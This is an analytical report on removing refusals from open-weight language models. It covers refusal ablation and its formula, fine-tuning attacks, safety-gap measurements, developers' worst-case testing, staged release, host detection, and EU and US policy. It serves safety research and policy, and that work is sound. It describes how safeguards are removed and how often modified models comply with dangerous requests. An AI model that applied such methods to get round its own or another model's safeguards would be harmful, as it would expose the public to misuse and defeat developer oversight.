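Download totals do not show how many people use a model, because Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person and someone who runs a model on a series of rented computers may download it again each time. The totals also miss copies that people share elsewhere. It is also a mistake to equate downloads with harm, as Düzgün (2026) did in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* by counting 2,428 downloads of malicious files as victims.

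The models generally behave as labeled. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and five unmodified ones on 50 prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Only 3.2% of the modified models' responses were errors or nonsense.

These results cover more than refusal ablation. The most compliant model was a merge of several others, and some other leading models combined refusal ablation with further fine-tuning. The prompts ranged from fraud and physical harm to political content that Chinese rules restrict. A high compliance rate is therefore good evidence that a model rarely refuses, but weaker evidence that it can help someone do serious damage.

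There is little evidence of actual misuse. NPR describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended refusal-removal software to a person planning scam calls. Several people on X said they had used modified models to make pornography. These accounts are evidence of interest and, in some cases, of use. None links a completed attack to a modified model or shows that the person could not have found the same help elsewhere.

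The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance, because people run these models on their own computers, where developers can't see the prompts. Criminals have little reason to disclose which model they used, and investigators may not be able to tell.

People also have legitimate reasons to use the models. Security researchers need help with requests that look malicious, and NPR reports that police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks. In the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), the developer of one refusal-removal program says that most demand comes from legitimate research. Nobody has measured what share of users have legitimate purposes. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues in the same report that the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after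 its release.

### Access for sale

Until recently, using an uncensored model usually meant downloading it. In October 2025, Sokhansanj checked a large service that sells access to AI models and found that only one of its 529 models was uncensored.

That had begun to change by September 2026, when a start-up was commercially offering a model with its refusals removed, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際* (2026), another Taiwanese news report. The company built it from a Chinese open-weight model released the previous month. It advertised the model for work that other AI systems refuse, such as offensive cybersecurity, and said the edit had preserved the original's reasoning, coding and agent abilities. A base model would lack much of what post-training adds to those abilities, which is another reason to doubt that the availability of base models makes refusal removal harmless.

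The company says its model still won't produce text involving child sexual abuse or self-harm, but Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were commercializing dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

Commercial access could add risk by letting people use a large model without having the hardware to run it. It could also restore some control, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can block requests and close accounts.

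### The safety gap

The harm an unrestricted model can do depends on what it knows and can do. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference in dangerous performance with and without safeguards the *safety gap*. They estimate dangerous performance by multiplying two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

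*Accuracy* is the share of questions a model answers correctly on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The researchers also checked only which of the four answers the model gave the highest probability, so they got a result even when the model would have refused. *Compliance* is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. A model scores high on the combined measure only if it has relevant knowledge and answers dangerous requests.

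The tests covered five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards had little effect on it. The original models typically complied with less than 5% of dangerous biology requests, but removing the safeguards raised compliance to as much as 95%.

If compliance rose from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model, the small model's score would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of 0.50 before rounding. The large model's score would rise from about 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of 0.77. These figures are illustrative, because actual compliance varied between models, but Dombrowski and colleagues did find that the gap grew with model size. They found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

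The calculation probably understates the large model's advantage in knowledge. Random guessing on a four-choice test gives 25% accuracy, so the small model is about 30 points above chance and the large one about 60. A model that complied with 95% of requests but answered at random would still score 0.24.

With their safeguards in place, most of the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. A developer who tests only the intact version could therefore conclude that a model with 405 billion parameters is about as safe as one with 1 billion. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which even unmodified complied with dangerous requests much more often than the others.

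The measure is a rough proxy. It combines a model's knowledge, measured on harmless questions, with its willingness to answer dangerous ones, and the model might be worse at answering the dangerous ones. It also doesn't test whether a person could carry out an attack with the model's help. Dombrowski and colleagues studied two model families with fairly ordinary safety training, so a model with stronger defenses might have a smaller gap.

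According to 何, Anthropic found that a recent open-weight model succeeded in 12% of its attempts to write working attacks on known browser flaws. With its safeguards removed, the model complied with every harmful request in Anthropic's tests. Removing refusals makes a model attempt harmful tasks, but its success rate still depends on its skill, which is likely to improve with each generation.

### How much of the gap comes from the method?

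A model can have a large safety gap and still add little risk when released. The gap is the difference between two versions of the same model, while marginal risk is the difference between the world with and without the release. If people could get equally good answers from an older model or a library book, the release may add little danger. A large gap is most worrying when the model can provide help that people couldn't already get elsewhere.

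The gap also measures the effect of removing safeguards by any method. Fine-tuning and refusal ablation both made the Llama models much more compliant, so a large gap would exist even if nobody had discovered the refusal direction. Publishing refusal ablation adds only the difference between what people can do with it and what they could have done by fine-tuning.

In Dombrowski and colleagues' quality tests, fine-tuning made answers worse and refusal ablation did not, but the damage from fine-tuning shrank as models got larger. Refusal ablation's quality advantage was therefore smallest on the largest models, where the safety gap was widest. A well-funded group that wants to misuse the most capable open-weight model can probably afford careful fine-tuning, so publishing refusal ablation may add little to what the group can do.

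The method probably makes more difference to people with few resources, who mostly use smaller models. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. Such models contain less knowledge than the largest ones, which limits the harm for now. But a published method also works on later models, as the start-up showed with a month-old release. In 2024, Wei and colleagues could assess the marginal risk for Llama-2, but not for the more capable models that would run on the same hardware two years later.

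## What should be released, and on what terms?

A team that finds a refusal direction can announce the discovery, explain the mathematics, share working code, share the direction it found in a particular model, or upload a copy of that model with the refusals removed. The company that trained the model has already decided separately whether to publish the weights. These releases help different people, and some are easier to reverse than others.

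### Six kinds of release

| Release | Who gains most | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A finding, such as "one direction largely controls refusals" | Researchers and developers, who learn what to study or fix | No |
| A mathematical method | Anyone who can turn a formula into a program, including attackers | No, and it may work on future models |
| Ready-to-run code | People without specialist skills, and developers who want to test their own models | Partly: copies remain, but they may not work on new models unless somebody updates them |
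| Directions or curvature data for a named model | People who already have that model's weights, including auditors and attackers | No, but the data loses its value when people move to another model |
| A modified *checkpoint* (a saved copy of a model's weights) | Anyone with suitable hardware | Partly: a host can delete its own copy but not other people's |
| The original weights | Businesses, researchers, hobbyists and attackers | No |

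People can run a modified checkpoint without knowing how it was made, while a finding is useful only to those who can develop it further. The checkpoint also adds the least to science, because other researchers can usually check a result without it by repeating the experiment.

Directions are harder to restrict. A refusal direction for a typical 8-billion-parameter model is a list of 4,096 numbers that takes up about 8 kilobytes, while the model takes up about 16 gigabytes, roughly two million times as much. No host could stop people from sharing something so small. Withholding it would also achieve little, because anyone with the weights of an ordinary chat model can calculate the direction with little compute. They can also calculate the curvature data behind capability-preserving edits from a small reference set. Keeping either secret would barely delay an attacker, but it would make results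 harder for an auditor to check.

The case for withholding a direction is stronger when a developer has made it hard to find. Muhamed and colleagues' defense, for example, uses a decoy to hide the real refusal direction. Publishing the real direction for a model with this defense would probably undo the protection for every copy of that model. A reasonable rule is to withhold model-specific data when it would be hard to recalculate, and otherwise to publish it if it helps others check the work.

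### How open should the research be?

Casper and colleagues argue for openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. They examined the public documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, some in only a sentence or two. Only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, came with a test of what the model could do after tampering. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or a way to trace copies. Developers may have done such work without reporting it, but then outsiders can't learn from it.

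Openness also exposes weak defenses. ReFAT looked strong in its inventors' tests, and its weakness against an automated search became clear only when another team could run its own attacks. If developers kept their methods and tests private, customers would have to trust claims that nobody else had checked.

The main objection is that disclosure works differently for open weights than for ordinary software. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser can tell the vendor privately and wait for a patch before publishing. Nobody can patch the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so delaying publication protects only future releases. This is a good reason to be careful with ready-to-run code for removing refusals, but a weaker reason to hide test results, because concealing a weakness leaves developers free to repeat it. Casper and colleagues' list of what should be open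 covers research, evaluations, reporting and documentation. They also accept that releasing some models' weights might enable serious misuse, even with safeguards.

Other researchers would decide case by case. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, borrows a test from biosecurity and asks whether a piece of research helps defenders more than attackers. Research into walls mostly helps defenders, while research into what viruses can do mostly helps attackers. Hobbhahn argues that general tools for understanding AI usually favor defenders but that some specific results may not, and suggests sharing doubtful results with only a select group. Under one version of this policy, researchers would share high-risk work with a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely.

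Hobbhahn is concerned about faster AI progress rather than misuse. Here, "defense" means research that makes AI systems behave as intended, and "attack" means research that makes them more powerful. The test is inconclusive for refusal removal, because the refusal direction led to both new defenses and thousands of modified models. Even Nanda did not foresee the demand for these models, so a policy that depends on predicting a paper's effects would have been unreliable in this case. Circulating a paper selectively also excludes independent researchers, who may be the ones to spot a mistake. A common reply to the whole approach is that research too dangerous to publish is often not worth doing.

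Nate Soares goes further in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), supporting the research but arguing that a better understanding of AI systems could also help developers make them more powerful. Soares expects that research good enough to make a real difference to safety would produce major capability improvements first, so researchers would need to start working in private before those improvements arrive. Soares proposes a network across organizations whose members share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance the most capable AI.

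The proposal is more moderate than its title suggests. Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to such insights, acknowledged that secrecy would slow the field's growth, and thought that openly published capabilities research was a much bigger problem. One commenter replied that secrecy would be especially harmful to software tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults. That commenter would accept AI progress being six months further along if it meant that developers routinely looked inside their models.

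This dispute has little bearing on refusal ablation, which makes a model more compliant but no more capable. By Soares's standard, capability-preserving editing is more likely to warrant secrecy because it could help a company improve its products, though easier factual corrections are a modest gain. A private network is also better suited to slowing AI progress than to preventing misuse. It could slow progress even if a few outsiders learned a secret, but a single leak could make a method for removing refusals available to everyone.

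### Restricting weights instead of methods

Another option is to leave the research open and control the weights. Scientists can go on publishing, and a company that keeps its weights private is protected against every method of editing out refusals, including ones not yet invented. The company or a government can also withdraw the model later, which no government could do if copies were on thousands of private computers. In June 2026, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to remove them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank.

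Adam Hadley, who runs the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, supports a limited form of this policy. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) argues that when a model is highly capable and its safeguards prove removable, the right response may be a controlled release or no release at all. But Hadley also counts open models among the most valuable developments in AI, because organizations can run them privately, under their own law and without depending on a foreign company.

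Restricting weights would also hold back research like that described in the earlier sections, almost all of which needed direct access to a model's parameters. Thinking Machines, which trains open-weight models, writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that researchers know how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. It also warns that without strong open models, expertise could become concentrated in a few laboratories.

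A restriction on releasing weights works only if it covers nearly every developer at a given level of capability. If American companies stopped releasing weights, Chinese developers could continue, and people everywhere could download their models.

For refusal removal, though, decisions about releasing weights can still achieve more than decisions about publishing methods, because refusal ablation is already public and nobody can withdraw it, while the most capable future models are not yet public. This is a good reason to test those models carefully before release, but a much weaker reason to withhold small models, which add little marginal risk.

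### Testing a model without its safeguards

A developer can check before release what its model would do without its refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss-120b. The researchers assumed an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one from scratch. Acting as that attacker, they first retrained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. They then trained it further to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in computer hacking.

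Testing only the released model can be misleading. On a set of long-form questions related to biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than human experts. The retrained version still did worse than experts on another test, which involved finding errors in laboratory procedures.

OpenAI tested whether the retrained model reached its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It compared the model with its own o3, which it had already judged to be below that level. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an existing open-weight model, with web browsing.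 It did worse than o3 at hacking. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold in either area, and the company released gpt-oss.

The comparison with other open models is biased towards caution. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training and left its competitors as they were, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what people could already do. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI built the model, set the threshold and judged the result. It shared only general details of the retraining and kept the retrained weights private. That makes sense, because the weights lacked refusals and had added training in dangerous subjects, so publishing them would have saved a real attacker much of the work.

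Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its Inkling models, which it released in 2026. It retrained them to comply with harmful requests, then tested their knowledge and skills related to hacking and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It also gave four outside organizations early access, including FAR.AI to test for dangerous capabilities and Apollo Research to look for signs of scheming or sabotage. Thinking Machines concluded that the retrained versions were comparable to existing open-weight models and offered no new help with these threats. However, its post gives no scores, so readers can't check the conclusion.

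In July 2026, Hadley reported knowing of no major open-weight release that had come with a published attempt by the developer to remove its own safeguards. OpenAI's study is a counterexample, but both companies describe retraining their models, not refusal ablation. Retraining gives an idea of what a well-funded group could do, while refusal ablation would give a better idea of what a hobbyist could do within days of the release. A thorough developer would run both tests, measure the quality of the answers as well as how often the model complies, and repeat the tests with the tools that users are likely to connect.

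Governments have also tested models shortly before release. Hadley describes a joint evaluation by British and American agencies of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The agencies published the evaluation on July 23, 2026, four days before the planned release of the weights. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. The agencies tested the version on Moonshot's servers, with its safety training intact. It still attempted to write attack code, so removing its refusals might have changed the result very little, though further training in hacking might have changed it more.

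Both companies asked whether their model added much to the risk from existing open models. If every developer asks only this question, small increases can add up. Suppose each new release is allowed to score up to 3 points higher on a dangerous-capability test than the best open model before it. After ten releases, open models could score 30 points higher, even though every developer correctly reported a small increase. Thinking Machines acknowledges that matching existing models is not enough, and OpenAI uses a fixed limit, its High threshold, as well as a comparison. A fixed limit is essential because comparisons alone don't cap the total increase in risk.

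A test result can also go out of date. OpenAI ran its study in 2025, but anyone with a copy of gpt-oss can still train it with newer methods or connect it to newer tools. If OpenAI repeats the test and gets a different result, it can't withdraw the copies people already have.

### Releasing in stages

One way to learn more before the irreversible step is to widen access gradually. Thinking Machines describes several forms of access that a developer can use before publishing weights:

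- Vetted defenders can use the model on the company's servers, so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.
- Vetted defenders can fine-tune it there to build protective tools.
- Vetted safety researchers can study its internal workings.
- The public can use it while the company watches for misuse.

Thinking Machines can block requests or withdraw access at any of these stages. It would publish a model's weights only if the evidence from earlier stages supported it, and it might never publish the weights of some models.

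This approach suits hacking risks especially well, because defenders can use the time to patch software. It offers less protection against fraud or harassment, where there may be nothing to patch. The stages must also last long enough for defenders to act, but not so long that newer models make their work irrelevant. Thinking Machines has not yet specified what evidence should justify each stage or what should stop the process. The company has a commercial interest in one of the stages, since it runs a fine-tuning service, Tinker.

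Vetted access to a model's internals would give researchers who study refusals much of what open weights provide. They could look for a refusal direction, test whether a defense still works after that direction is removed, and report the result before the developer publishes anything. But the developer would choose who gets access, and might prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Casper and colleagues note that some major developers already impose legal or technical obstacles on good-faith safety testing. Giving independent researchers a right to publish their results would make vetted access more credible.

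Some engineers hope to find a technical middle ground between closed and open models. A developer could keep some layers on its own server and let users run the rest, but an attacker might reconstruct the missing layers, and sending data back and forth slows the model down. Encryption could let people hold a copy that works only with the developer's cooperation. According to Casper and colleagues, current encryption methods are practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, while even small chat models have billions.

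### What hosts can enforce

After a model is released, the websites that distribute it are one of the few remaining points of control. Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that violate their content policies. Scale is part of the reason, since tracing which models on Hugging Face descend from which others would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Some uploads also combine several parent models.

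Thousands of modified models are easy to find because they are openly labeled as lacking safeguards. Hadley included two modified models in a test of how AI systems respond to requests related to terrorism. Both could be downloaded from mainstream sites at the time, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. For openly labeled models, a host's main problem is deciding whether to ban them. A ban would also affect security researchers and other legitimate users, and it would give uploaders a reason to drop the labels, making the models harder to count and study.

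For unlabeled models, the algebra of refusal ablation suggests a possible check. If W is one of the original weight matrices and r is a refusal direction of length one, deleting r from the matrix's output gives

W′ = W − rrᵀW

The edited matrix differs from the original by −rrᵀW, which changes the output along only one direction, and this direction is the same in every matrix edited this way. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to leave such a simple pattern. A host with the original model could subtract the original weights from the edited ones and look for it.

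This is deduced from the formula and has not been tested as a detection system. Further training, merging, or the compression that many uploaders use to fit models on consumer hardware could hide the pattern. An edit that makes answers shorter or prevents mistaken refusals could also leave the same kind of pattern, so a host that detected one would still need to test how the model behaves.

Hosts could have a large effect by focusing on the few accounts whose models get most of the downloads. But anyone who had already downloaded those models could upload them again, on the same site or another one.

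Companies that run models for customers may have more lasting control. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people who want a modified version would have to use someone else's hardware. Hadley argues that these companies should carry out reasonable checks on customers who run modified models at scale. A company in a country with weak rules could refuse to do this, and well-funded groups could buy their own hardware. But this control can still work after the weights are public, at least for the largest models.

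### The European rules

The EU's AI Act is binding law and applies to open-weight models. Since August 2025, it has set rules for providers of *general-purpose AI models*, which include most large language models. Under Article 53, a provider must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

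A provider is exempt from the two documentation requirements if it releases the model under a free and open-source license and publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines interpret "open-source" strictly. For example, a license doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or sets extra conditions for companies with many users.

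The exemption does not apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Whether or not the weights are open, providers of these models must evaluate them (including through adversarial testing), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. Testing a model with its refusals removed would be a natural way to assess the risks of an open release, though the Act doesn't prescribe it.

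People who modify a model face much lighter rules. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a modifier as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would mean further training on about 5 trillion. The 300-million-token attack on the models in *Deep Ignorance* would fall far below that threshold if someone used it on such a model, and refusal ablation requires no training.

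The threshold spares small companies heavy paperwork when they adapt a model, but computing power is a poor measure of how an edit affects safety. Someone could remove nearly all of a model's refusals without becoming a provider under these rules, while a company that spent months teaching the same model a new language might become one. Other laws may still apply to how people use a modified model, but in practice the Act's model rules place most of the responsibility on the original developer, who has to act before release.

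The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin fining providers of general-purpose models. Providers that put a model on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### American policy

The United States relies mainly on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a framework under which developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" 30 days before release, as described in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities, according to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).

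A review before release would be especially useful for open weights, but the administration has not published the finished framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that in August even companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models. Some worried that exclusion would steer customers toward closed models that appeared to have government approval. A test based on hacking would also miss a model whose main danger was in biology.

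Six companies made broader promises on September 29, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The controls should cover a model's capabilities and behavior during training and deployment.

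Mascellino's account mentions no separate commitment on open weights. The signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, all of which have released open-weight models, so the controls during training could apply to some of these releases. Monitoring during deployment can't cover models that people run on their own computers, because the company can't see what they do with them. The accord creates no legal requirements, and no Chinese developer signed it.

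Congress has considered both promoting open models and controlling advanced ones. In September, it advanced a bill to encourage the use of American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Three broader proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, would each let the government block dangerous models, as *Transformer* reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by early December. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. This timing matters for open weights because blocking a model after people have downloaded it would achieve much less.

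The most detailed recent American document on open models is the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, which two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, released on November 20, 2026. Their investigation focused on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, including how developers trained the models and whether those developers copied capabilities from American systems. The chairs examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

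Much of the report concerns economic dependence, but it also addresses the removal of safeguards. In their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairs cite an American developer's finding that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They add that anyone could strip the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also point to breaches at South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are evidence that criminals can use open models, but they would be evidence about refusal removal only if the attacker had needed a modified version.

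Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models and a "bill of materials" listing the AI models inside a product. The chairs would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but they don't propose ending open releases.

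These measures could reduce the government's dependence on Chinese developers and help companies learn which models they are running, but they would do little to stop someone from downloading a Chinese model and removing its refusals. A successful American initiative would have the same problem, because anyone could edit its models too. The chairs' concern about safeguards that are easy to remove is therefore a reason to test American open models with their refusals removed before releasing them.
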